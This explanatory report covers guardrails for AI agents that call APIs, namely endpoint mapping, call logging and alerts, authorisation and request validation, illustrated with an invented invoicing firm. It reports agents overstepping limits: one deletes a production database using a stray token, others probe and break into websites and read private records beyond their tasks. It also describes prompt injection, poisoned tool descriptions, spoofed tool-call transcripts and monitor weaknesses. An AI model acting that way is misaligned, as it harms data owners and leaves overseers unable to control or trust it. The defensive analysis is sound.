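# Endpoint mapping, monitoring, authorisation and request validation for AI agents that call APIs

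## How an agent's API call travels, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The agent reaches much of that software through application programming interfaces (APIs), which also let a shop's website charge a card. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an API as a collection of endpoints that operate on data through some protocol. An endpoint is one callable operation. On the web it usually consists of a method, such as GET to read or DELETE to remove, and a path that names the thing to act on.

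An agent with access to an API can call operations that nobody meant it to use, or use permitted operations on the wrong records. Engineers can guard against this in four main ways: mapping every endpoint before the agent goes into service, logging its calls, with alerts for those outside the API's published description, authorising each call in detail, and validating the form of each request. These guardrails did not originate with agents, and Chandramouli and Butcher recommend versions of all four for APIs of every kind.

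Firm 7 is an invented company that keeps its accounts with an online invoicing service and uses an agent to remind customers of unpaid bills. The invoicing service owns the API, and Firm 7 operates the agent. Somebody at Firm 7 asks the agent to email a reminder for invoice 12.

### The path of one call

Before any of this, Firm 7's software gives the model a set of tool definitions. A tool is an operation that the model can request. Its definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the inputs it accepts. The tools here include `send_reminder`, which takes an invoice number and a channel, and `get_invoice`, which takes an invoice number. The invoicing API has its own, longer schema, which declares its endpoints and the fields that each accepts.

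The model reads the request and the tool definitions, then writes a structured call containing a tool's name and arguments. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model receives only a tool's schema and result, never its code, and never runs anything itself. Firm 7's software takes the arguments, builds the API request `POST /invoices/12/reminders` with the field `channel` set to "email", attaches a credential and sends it.

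The credential is a secret or a signed token that links the call to an account. The simplest kind, an API key, works for whoever holds it, so the server cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. Other tokens carry a scope, a label for what the holder may do. But Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient or the task.

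The request may pass through a gateway, a server that sits in front of one or more APIs, matches each request to its endpoint, applies rules such as rate limits and forwards the requests it allows. The API server processes the request and sends a response. Firm 7's software adds the response to the conversation, and the model either calls another tool or finishes. Errors return the same way. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* notes that after an invalid call, the software can return the error to the model, which will then try the tool again. A refusal therefore rarely ends a run.

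Some tools follow a shorter path. Anthropic runs web search and web page retrieval on its own servers, and such a call has usually finished by the time the operator's software receives any record of it.

Many agents now find and call tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's software sends a `tools/list` request to an MCP server, receives the tool definitions, and later sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments. The server then turns that call into whatever the underlying API needs. MCP's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the post announcing the protocol's July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That release puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can act on it without opening the request body. The arguments stay in the body unless the server's author marks them for copying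 into headers, so a gateway that reads only the tool's name cannot identify which invoice a reminder is about.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Microsoft, in an April 2026 post introducing its own toolkit for governing MCP calls, objects that the protocol has no built-in step for evaluating policy before a call runs. Both descriptions are accurate, because the specification makes whoever writes each server responsible for the checks but provides no common mechanism for them, and anyone can write a server.

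### What the agent sees and what it can reach

The tools available to a model, the endpoints its credential can access and the endpoints listed in the documentation often differ. Firm 7's agent has two tools. If its credential is an ordinary account key, that key may also allow it to create invoices, change bank details or delete records, because the invoicing service sets permissions for the account regardless of the agent's tools. MCP allows a server to show each caller only the tools its credential permits, but does not require this.

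In April 2026 this gap let an AI agent delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS was using the agent in the coding program Cursor and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to call `volumeDelete` in a one-line web request. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API carried them out immediately. Because the token was valid, the server treated the request like one from a deployment script. Railway later recovered the data and extended the delay to the API.

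Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead, and says its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That seems too strong, because the tools limit only what an agent can do through that server. A forgotten token on the same machine would still work.

Documentation does not limit which endpoints an agent can call either. Most organisations have gaps in their API inventories, according to Chandramouli and Butcher. Shadow endpoints, which work but are undocumented, start out as debugging aids, tests or quick fixes. Older endpoints stay in service because some caller has not yet moved to the replacement. People once had to search for these endpoints, but *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) presents Unbrowse, a system that collects such interfaces from observed web traffic and pools them in a shared index for agents to call.

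### How an agent differs from an ordinary client

An agent starts from a goal and works out its API calls as it goes, so nobody can read them beforehand as they could with a nightly billing script. The agent also has to find information that the script's author would have known. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about a recently opened branch when the endpoint requires an exact store number.

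Some models fill such gaps by guessing. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on commercial APIs. When shown all twenty of an endpoint's parameters, two models filled in, in every call, a field whose value they could not have known. Five others never did, so this behaviour is specific to certain models rather than common to all agents. Servers do not always reject a bad guess. One people-search service expected company sizes in the form "51,200". When it received "51-200", it reported success and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter.

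Agents also access more than the task requires. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's permissions. In one, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email went through private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. There was no attacker. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by reading data they did not need. Weaker models overstepped less but also finished fewer tasks. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, and Cao and colleagues do not present the figures as rates for everyday use. A human check of 20 tasks found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them, so some of the overreach may have been hard to avoid. Even so, on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without overstepping.

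Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Surapani and colleagues work through a case close to Firm 7's. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a sentence requesting a payment, the agent passes this on to a second agent that handles finance, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) planted instructions in files for an agent running on GPT-5.1, and without defences the agent acted outside its task in 90% of runs. This result, from a single model, shows that prompt injection happens easily but not how often it happens in practice.

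Agents' speed makes these problems worse. *ToolMinimize* (2026) estimates that one user request can set off 5 to 20 tool calls, and Microsoft warns of agents that keep retrying a failing server until other services fail too. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

### Five calls from Firm 7's agent

Suppose that the invoicing API's schema declares the reminder endpoint, with `channel` as its only field, and the endpoint for reading an invoice. Over a few weeks the agent makes these calls:

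| Call | Request | Declared in the schema? | Whose invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `POST /invoices/12/reminders` with `channel` "email" | Yes | Firm 7's |
| B | The same, plus the field `waive_fee` | Endpoint yes, field no | Firm 7's |
| C | `DELETE /invoices/12` | No | Firm 7's |
| D | `POST /invoices/90/reminders` with `channel` "email" | Yes | Another firm's |
| E | A read of one of its invoices, the thousandth in an hour | Yes | Firm 7's |

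Call A is the one Firm 7 wants.

Call B might occur because a customer complained about a late fee and the model made up a field for waiving it. The schema doesn't show how the server will handle the extra field. The server may reject the request. It may ignore the field, in which case the agent could tell the customer that the fee is gone when it isn't. Or leftover code may act on `waive_fee`, and Firm 7 loses money that no one there agreed to give up.

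Call C goes to a shadow endpoint. The credential is valid and the invoice belongs to Firm 7, but the operation is wrong. Firm 7 wanted reminders sent, and instead it lost the record of a debt. Neither of the agent's two tools makes this call, so the agent must have sent it another way, such as from a command line, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

Call D has the same form as call A and differs only in the invoice number. The model may have misread an invoice or picked the number up from an email. If the server sends the reminder, another firm's customer gets a demand for payment that the firm never requested. Detecting the error requires knowing who owns invoice 90, and the request doesn't contain that information.

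There may be nothing wrong with call E. Each of the thousand reads is proper by itself. A thousand in an hour could mean that the agent is stuck in a loop, that injected text has made it copy the whole customer list, or that someone has asked for a full year-end reconciliation.

### Where the four guardrails act

The model's own instructions are the easiest place to put a rule, but a poor one. In Microsoft's test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, an agent with only written safety instructions broke policy at a rate of 26.67%. Microsoft ran the test in support of its toolkit, but Surapani and colleagues also conclude from the research literature that something outside the model has to decide on the calls it proposes.

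Mapping happens before deployment and produces an endpoint map, which lists what the agent could reach. The map doesn't block any calls until someone acts on it by removing an endpoint, narrowing a credential or writing a rule. Authorisation and validation both check a live call before the server executes it. Chandramouli and Butcher put authorisation first because validation error messages can leak information to unauthorised callers, such as the fact that a name is already in use. Logging runs alongside these checks, and software can write the entry as the call arrives. But an alert that only notifies a person takes effect after the call has gone through, so it can only help protect against later calls.

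The live checks can run in three places: the agent's own software, a gateway and the API server. Surapani and colleagues divide these more finely, into six, and find the same trade-off along the whole path. A check close to the model can take the task into account but is easier to bypass, while one close to the data is hard to bypass but is often based only on a credential. For example, Firm 7's software has the user's request for a reminder on invoice 12, while the invoicing service has the record of who owns invoice 90. A rule in Railway's MCP server could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's request went straight to the API.

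## The case for mapping every endpoint before deployment

The main argument for listing an API's endpoints before deploying an agent is that nobody can write a rule for an endpoint they don't know about, set an alert on it, or notice that an agent's credential gives access to it. A rule has to name what it covers, and Chandramouli and Butcher treat it as a precondition that a protection refer to particular resources and the operations on them.

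OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included *Improper Inventory Management* in its 2023 list for APIs. The entry gives the example of a social network that limited how often anyone could guess a password-reset code, using a separate component in front of its official API. A researcher found a beta host that ran the same API without that component, and could reset any user's password by trying six-digit codes until one worked.

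Companies that sell API tools make the same argument more forcefully. Chehab, head of security at the API company Postman, writes in SiliconANGLE's *Weak API controls are one of the biggest threats* (2026) that attackers won't need novel exploits for AI agents, because they can look for the API that a company forgot to list. Akamai says its discovery product often finds 30% to 40% more endpoints than the documentation lists. That figure comes from the seller, and customers who buy a discovery tool may have worse records than most companies.

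A gateway that refuses everything except a short list of permitted endpoints reduces the need for a complete map. Call C would fail even if nobody at Firm 7 knew that the invoicing API had a delete operation. Such a list is easy to write for an agent with two tools. But requests to another host can bypass the gateway, as they did in OWASP's example. With such a gateway in place, finding every host, old version and credential that bypasses it matters more than listing every endpoint behind it.

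### Shadow endpoints and surplus access

Shadow endpoints are endpoints that work but are not in the documentation. The agent's surplus access consists of the endpoints that its credential gives access to but its tools do not use.

These gaps overlap only partly. If the endpoint for changing bank details is documented, it is surplus access for Firm 7's agent but not a shadow endpoint. The delete operation in call C is both. A debugging endpoint that only the invoicing service's own staff can call is a shadow endpoint that Firm 7's agent can't use.

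Different people also have to close the gaps. The invoicing service can document a shadow endpoint or switch it off, and Firm 7 can ask for a narrower key if the service offers one.

The PocketOS deletion shows how easy it is to underestimate what an agent can access. According to Hackread, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from real customers. Comparing the agent's tools with its assigned credential would have missed the stray token that gave access to the production system. To find everything an agent can access, its operator also has to search the machine the agent runs on for other credentials.

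### Four sources for a map

| Source | What it misses | What it lists by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Shadow endpoints | Endpoints that no longer work |
| Source code | Endpoints on outside servers, or added while the program runs | Endpoints in the code that outsiders can't reach |
| Recorded traffic | Anything that nobody called during the recording | Mistyped paths, web pages, one endpoint counted as several |
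| Active probing | Paths that nobody thinks to try | Endpoints that seem to exist because of an ambiguous error |

When a specification exists, it is the easiest source to use. *OASIS* (2026) notes that many web services have no specification and that other specifications stop matching the code as the API changes. It presents a system that infers a specification and checks it against the running service. A scoring program tests each statement in the specification by sending requests based on it and comparing the replies. The system costs about one cent per route in API fees, so expense is not a good reason to have no specification.

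Reading the source code can reveal endpoints that nobody uses or remembers. But it also over-reports, as Yang, Zhong and colleagues point out in *APISENSOR* (2026), because code often defines endpoints that serve only internal calls. Most web services also keep their code private. Firm 7 can't read the invoicing service's code, so it has to rely on the specification, traffic and probing.

Probing means calling an endpoint to see whether it works. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a simple version, which takes each known path and tries the methods that its schema doesn't declare. A server that doesn't support a method should return status code 405 or 501. Some servers return 403 ("forbidden") instead to avoid revealing information, so the tester can't tell a protected endpoint from a missing one.

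This method suits call C well. The invoicing schema declares `GET /invoices/12`, so the tester would try `DELETE` on the same path. If the request succeeds, it will delete invoice 12. Testers can avoid this by probing a copy that holds dummy invoices, if the copy has the same endpoints as the live service. Firm 7 would also need the invoicing service's permission and help, since it doesn't own the API.

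### Rebuilding a map from traffic

Yang and colleagues' program, APISENSOR, works out an API's endpoints from recorded requests. This is difficult because a gateway often carries traffic for several applications. The paths `/account/info/get` and `/accounting/info/gen` look alike but may belong to different services. The traffic also includes requests for images and scripts alongside the API calls.

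APISENSOR first discards requests that aren't API calls. It drops requests for files ending in `.js` or `.png`, for example, those with paths such as `/static/`, and those whose `Content-Type` header, which gives the format of the data, is missing or indicates a web page or an image. It then gives each remaining request a score z, a weighted sum of features such as its method, its path depth and whether it carries structured data. It computes p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and removes requests with p below 0.01, so this second filter catches only extreme cases.

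The filter's rule about missing headers could make it discard deletions, the kind of call that Firm 7 has most reason to look for. A deletion often carries no data in either direction, so it may have no `Content-Type` header.

Next, the program normalises each path by removing the host name, anything after a question mark, and stray slashes. This makes requests easier to compare, but removing the host name erases the difference between a beta host and an official one. In OWASP's example, a map made this way would have listed one password-reset endpoint instead of two.

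The third step splits each path at its slashes and places it in a prefix tree, in which paths that begin alike share a branch. The program puts a wildcard at any position that takes many different values. Requests to `/invoices/12/reminders` and `/invoices/13/reminders` both match the template `/invoices/*/reminders`.

Requests under one template can still do different things, so the last step groups them by features such as their query parameters and the size and nesting of their data. For a template with enough requests, the program builds a matrix A of the similarities between them and learns a vector for each request, which becomes a row of a matrix Z. Training minimises the sum of squared differences between A and σ(ZZᵀ), where σ is the S-shaped function that the filter uses. Similar requests get vectors that point in similar directions. A second term, with an adjustable weight, draws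 the vectors into compact groups. Where the data are too sparse, the program uses k-means, a simpler grouping method, and leaves templates with fewer than three requests as they are.

Yang and colleagues tested APISENSOR on six open-source web applications, among them the file store Nextcloud and Dify, a platform for building applications on language models. They used each application through a browser, recorded more than 10,000 requests and spent 32 person-hours labelling the 199 endpoints involved. On average, 95.9% of the endpoints that APISENSOR reported were real, and it found 94.4% of the labelled ones. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 94.9%.

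The results table in the APISENSOR paper shows an older method, LogCluster, with a higher F1 score on two of the six applications, although the text says APISENSOR scored best on all six. LogCluster scored 92.9% to APISENSOR's 91.7% on the ticket-booking system Train-Ticket, and 94.7% to 92.3% on the social network HumHub. APISENSOR's advantage was greatest on more complex applications such as Dify, where it scored 98.3% and the best rival scored 79.8%.

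The 94.4% figure doesn't measure how much of each application the recordings covered, because the labelled endpoints came from the recorded traffic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that endpoints behind rare conditions or particular user roles may never appear.

Mixing the traffic of all the applications reduced the share of endpoints found to 84.9%, although 98.3% of those reported were still real, giving an F1 score of 91.1%. Adding irrelevant requests, such as health checks and analytics, lowered the F1 score by only half a point. Oddly formatted paths lowered it to 83.0%, but no competing method reached 70% under the same conditions. The noise was artificial, and traffic through a real gateway may be noisier.

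Most of the benefit comes from the simpler steps. Removing filtering and normalisation cut the share of reported endpoints that were real from 98% to 33%, and removing templates cut the share of real endpoints found from 86% to 18%. Replacing the graph method with k-means reduced the share found only to 70%.

In Dify, APISENSOR found several working endpoints that the official API reference left out. One of them, `/console/api/apps/{id}/api-keys`, manages the keys that other programs use for access. An agent that can call it might be able to issue itself a new credential. A core collaborator on Dify confirmed that the reference no longer matched the code.

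Dify's own web console depends on those endpoints, so they were in regular use. But a forgotten debugging endpoint doesn't appear in traffic until somebody calls it. If the delete operation in call C is such an endpoint, a map built from traffic will show it only after the agent has used it.

### Listing an agent's tools

An operator also needs a reliable list of the agent's tools to measure surplus access, which can be hard to get when the tools come from several libraries and MCP servers. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reconstructs the list before deployment and then restricts the tools while the agent runs.

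In the offline phase, the system starts from the agent's main program file, follows its imports and configuration files, and collects everything that looks like a tool. For each candidate, a language model writes a request that should trigger the tool, the agent runs in a controlled environment, and the execution log shows whether the tool ran. The system then writes a new description of the tool from the inputs and outputs it observed. It also guesses at tools it may have missed and tests those the same way. Finally, it labels tools that make lasting changes outside the agent as high-risk and read-only tools as low-risk.

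Betser and colleagues tested this on 500 agents with tools drawn from a pool of 20. The system found 99.7% of the tools and reported no false ones. The test runs were essential, since code analysis alone reported about 3.5 false tools for every real one.

Missing code is a bigger problem. When Betser and colleagues removed ten of an agent's 20 tools from the extracted list to simulate outdated code, the guessing step raised the share of tools found from 50% to only 60%. With a checklist that named all 20, the system found 98%, but anyone who can supply such a checklist already has most of a map.

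Some attacks hide instructions in a tool's description, for example to make the agent call a second tool that the user never asked for. In Betser and colleagues' tests, the success rate of these attacks fell to zero once the system replaced the descriptions with new ones.

The online phase limits the tools at each step of a task. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all its low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it requested. If it proposes both, the software allows the low-risk tools and postpones the high-risk ones. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call using a short summary of the task's progress.

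Betser and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and 629 versions with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the attack success rate fell from 24.3% to 2.3%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%. The agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

These results mainly support checking live calls. Task completion fell significantly when Betser and colleagues removed the progress summaries, which are unrelated to mapping. The map contributes the risk labels. Far more attacks succeeded when they labelled every tool low-risk, and the agent completed fewer tasks when they labelled every tool high-risk.

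The labels also explain most of the attacks that still got through. In the tasks using Slack, a messaging program, one planted instruction asked the agent to visit a website. The system counted that as reading and labelled the tool low-risk, and the attack worked about half the time. A tool that only reads can still do harm if it fetches medical records or visits an address that belongs to an attacker.

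A list of tools can also understate an agent's access. If Firm 7's agent has a command line, the list shows one tool, but the agent can use it to send requests to any endpoint its key allows. Firm 7 would have to compare the tools with the key's permissions to see the problem.

### How maps age

A map made before deployment starts to go out of date the next time the API changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions across 8,900 MCP servers. The servers' registry records changes to their descriptions, package names and network addresses, but keeps no versions of their tool definitions. If an update turned a tool that reads invoices into one that also deletes them, the registry would not record the change.

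Chandramouli and Butcher recommend running automatic scans on a schedule and comparing the specifications with live traffic. Mapping then becomes ongoing work, because somebody has to investigate each difference.

Unbrowse, the system in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, faces the same problem across many websites. Its shared index covered about 10,000 endpoints on more than 500 sites when the paper appeared. Each entry has a freshness score of 1/(1 + d/30), where d is the number of days since its last update, so the score falls to half after 30 days. Every six hours, the software on each agent's machine re-tests endpoints and flags any whose responses have changed form. It repeats only `GET` requests, because these should be safe to run again, so it doesn't re-test endpoints that write or delete, which can do the most damage.

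### When agents make the map

Unbrowse also shows that an agent may have little need for an endpoint map made by someone else. When an agent needs something from a website, the software looks for a suitable endpoint in its local store and then in the shared index. If it finds none, it opens a browser, works out the endpoints behind the page and adds them to the index. *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, whose lead author works for Unbrowse, reports a test on 20 new sites in which this discovery process took a median of 8.2 seconds and produced a publishable entry for 18.

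If an agent can find a website's internal endpoints in seconds, the owner gains little by not knowing about them. This weakens the common objection that a full list of endpoints would help an intruder. OWASP does advise showing documentation only to people with permission to use the API. Chandramouli and Butcher also recommend revealing little, even in error codes, because a server that returns 403 for records that exist and 404 for those that don't lets a stranger work out which ones are there. But they insist that obscurity provides no security by itself.

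The owner still needs to protect the map. The inventory that Chandramouli and Butcher recommend includes network addresses and the state of policy enforcement for each API, so an intruder could use a stolen copy to find the unprotected ones.

A shared index also carries the risk that someone will contribute an entry that sends an agent's data to their own server. Unbrowse checks the structure of new entries and lowers the score of those that fail in use, but *Internal APIs Are All You Need* acknowledges that an entry could pass the first check and become malicious later. Even if Firm 7 maps the invoicing API carefully, its agent might still rely on a stranger's entry to call it.

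### What Firm 7 gains

Mapping helps more with call C than with the other calls Firm 7 would want to prevent. The invoicing service can find the delete operation in its code, or by probing a test copy, and then remove it or block ordinary account keys from using it. Firm 7 can search for stray credentials and consider whether an agent that sends reminders needs a command line.

Call B uses a known endpoint, so a list of endpoints alone would miss it. To reveal `waive_fee`, a map would also need to cover the fields each endpoint accepts, including those not declared in its schema.

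Calls D and E go to endpoints that Firm 7 already knows about and wants its agent to use, so even a complete, current map would give no reason to stop either call.

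## The case for logging calls and raising alerts

People need a record of what Firm 7's agent did in order to notice that it sent a reminder about another firm's invoice (call D) or read a thousand invoices in an hour (call E).

People who write rules for an agent's API calls can't foresee every call, because the agent chooses its calls as it goes. A log also records the calls that no rule covers, so people can work out afterwards what happened. Logging doesn't interrupt useful work either. A mistaken alert takes somebody a few minutes to read, whereas blocking a call by mistake leaves a customer without the reminder that Firm 7 wanted to send.

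### Agents on public data sites

In September 2026, outside investigators Cable, Chiu and colleagues reported in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that AI agents had been probing public data sites for months. In the public records of a web security service, they found tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents looking up statistics. On three occasions in May and June, after ordinary requests had failed, agents tried to exploit security flaws in the sites. One target was an Australian government health website. The agents' tasks had nothing to do with security, so their operator had little reason to write a rule against break-ins.

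Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, but their records were incomplete. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia disclosed, at about the same time, that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public government information.

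On 26 September the engineer Rowan Howard-Jones published a similar finding about UNCTADstat, the statistics portal of the UN's trade and development body. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Howard-Jones counted more than 16,000 scans between 13 April and 19 June and considers it highly likely that OpenAI ran the agents. The agents were looking for public statistics, but they guessed at the API's fields to find endpoints and continued after the portal rejected requests. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

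All this came to light late. Howard-Jones published more than five months after the scans of the UN portal began and 14 weeks after they stopped. Cable and colleagues traced agent activity on other sites back to at least 6 March and found weaker signs from November 2025. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added more government sites but identified no access to non-public information on them. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of such activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

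These cases are stronger evidence for keeping records than for relying on alerts. The UN portal automatically rate-limited 82 requests, about half a percent of the total, but the requests kept coming. The records that exposed the agents had been public for months before anyone pieced them together.

### Reconstructing a break-in

Records matter most after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices trying to understand why (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to the summary in *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they reviewed 1.2 million cache entries and roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

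The investigators had AI models to help them read, but the models repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Tool calls were successfully spoofed in at least 96 transcripts, so a transcript from the agent's side isn't always a reliable record of which tools ran. Investigators can check such a transcript against a second log if one is kept at a gateway or server that the agent can't write to.

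OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A list of suspicious calls alone would hardly have supported that conclusion, which is about what the agents were trying to do.

### What a useful log entry holds

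Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, built training data for a detector from entries that held a timestamp, an agent identifier, the tool, its parameters and a status code. Firm 7 would want somewhat more. For call B, in which the agent adds an undeclared field to a reminder, a full entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry for call B | Use |
|---|---|---|
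| Time | 14:02:31 | Ordering and counting calls |
| Session | 418, "remind customer, invoice 12" | Linking the call to the user's request |
| Agent and user | Reminder agent, for an accounts clerk | Finding someone to ask |
| Credential's identifier | Key number 3 | Spotting a key the agent shouldn't have |
| Host, method and path | Invoicing API, `POST /invoices/12/reminders` | Finding the endpoint in the schema |
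| Fields and values | `channel` "email", `waive_fee` true | Finding undeclared fields or odd values |
| Result | Status 200 and the response body | Checking whether the call worked |
| Schema version | 31 | Judging the call by the schema then in force |

The log entry should identify the credential without containing it. Otherwise anyone who can read the log can use the credential, and the log becomes another place where an agent might find a stray token, as the agent at PocketOS did.

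Neither company can fill in every row alone. Firm 7's software can log the session and the user's request, and the invoicing service can log what its server did. The same request number in both logs would let the companies match the entries.

### An alert rule for off-schema calls

An off-schema call uses an endpoint, field or value that the API's schema doesn't declare. A rule to catch such calls takes only a few lines:

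```
for each call in the log:
    look up its host, method and path in the schema
    if the schema has no such endpoint:
        alert "undeclared endpoint"
    otherwise, for each field in the call:
        if the endpoint does not declare the field:
            alert "undeclared field"
        else if the value has the wrong type or is not allowed:
            alert "undeclared value"
```

The schema declares `GET` for `/invoices/12` but not `DELETE`, so call C triggers the first alert. Call B triggers the second because of `waive_fee`. The rule passes call A, the wanted reminder, but it also passes D and E because both have exactly the form the schema describes.

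The rule can catch call C only if it runs on a log that includes the call. The agent made that call without using either of its tools, so a log of tool calls at Firm 7 would have no entry for it. The invoicing service could run the rule on its server's log, or on a gateway's log if the call went through one.

Staff can use the results of flagged calls to decide which to read first. If the server responded that the endpoint doesn't exist, the agent guessed wrong and probably did no harm. If the deletion succeeded, Firm 7 has lost a record and the service has found a shadow endpoint.

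Most false alarms come from gaps in the schema. For example, Dify's web console regularly uses endpoints that its official API reference omits, so a rule based on that reference would raise an alert whenever somebody opened a page that uses one of them. But one correction to the schema clears every alert about the same endpoint.

Call E needs a rule about volume, such as an alert when one session reads more than 200 invoices in an hour. That rule would also flag a year-end reconciliation. If the log includes the user's request, a reviewer could quickly tell whether the alert was a false alarm.

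### Learning what normal looks like

Someone has to think of counting reads and choose the figure of 200. Alternatively, software can learn an agent's normal behaviour from its logs and flag departures from it. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, which needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, as recorded by a gateway.

One example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then consults orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

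TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels, initially by the earliest position where each appears in past runs. Tools that the agent uses in either order can share a level. In this example, the keyword lookup is on level one, the analysis on level two and the departments on level three. The system then splits each past run into short units that move down the levels, such as lookup, analysis, orthopaedics. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For instance, from runs about knee pain and arm pain, it derives the rule that either symptom can lead to orthopaedics.

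TraceAegis splits each new run into units the same way. It flags the run if any unit is unfamiliar, for example if the agent consults orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms. If every unit is familiar, it checks the conditions and flags the run if any are broken, such as when foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, they created 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 for the hospital and 0.932 for purchasing. (The paper's introduction rounds these scores and swaps them.) DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 0.850 and 0.842. Without the levels, TraceAegis's hospital score fell to 0.756, so most of the improvement depends on splitting runs into units.

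The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that each test used 300 benign runs, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of them (roughly 3%) in the hospital test and about 21 (roughly 7%) in the purchasing test.

In a trial at a technology company, TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 planted disturbances in an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. This result does not measure false alarms.

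All three agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, which suits the method. An agent that plans each task afresh will often produce harmless but unrecorded sequences, which TraceAegis would flag. TraceAegis also relies on the past runs being normal. New data can add to the learned relations but never remove any, so an attack in those runs would continue to count as normal.

A more basic limitation of every monitor that learns from one deployment is that it may not work once the agent's language model changes. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on healthy runs of one agent, then applied it to an agent that used a different language model for the same task. The monitor did little better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It worked well after retraining on the second agent. If Firm 7 replaces the model behind its agent,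 it has to retrain the monitor.

### How much the content of calls matters

Logs are less sensitive if they leave out what the calls contain. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much this weakens attack detection.

Zavrak represented each session as a graph, with one node for each tool call. One kind of link joins consecutive calls. Another joins two calls when text from the first one's response appears in the second one's arguments, as when an agent reads an address from a file and then writes to that address. Each node's features come in two versions. The metadata version has the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments that doesn't reveal them. The content version has 768 numbers, half for the arguments and half for the response, from a language model that gives similar numbers to texts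 with similar meanings.

The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, file management and web search. It contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the inputs to tools, their outputs, or both. A second dataset, ATBench, has 502 benign sessions and 497 attacks across 2,084 tools. Zavrak also tested the two datasets combined, with extra benign sessions added.

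Zavrak compared detectors using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each session a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold chosen by the user. The curve shows how the share of attacks caught and the share of benign sessions flagged change as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign session, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

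| Features and detector, on RAS-Eval | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Metadata, graph network | 0.640 |
| Content, neural networks | 0.891 to 0.917 |
| Content, logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Content, random forest | 0.974 |
| Content, XGBoost | 0.975 |

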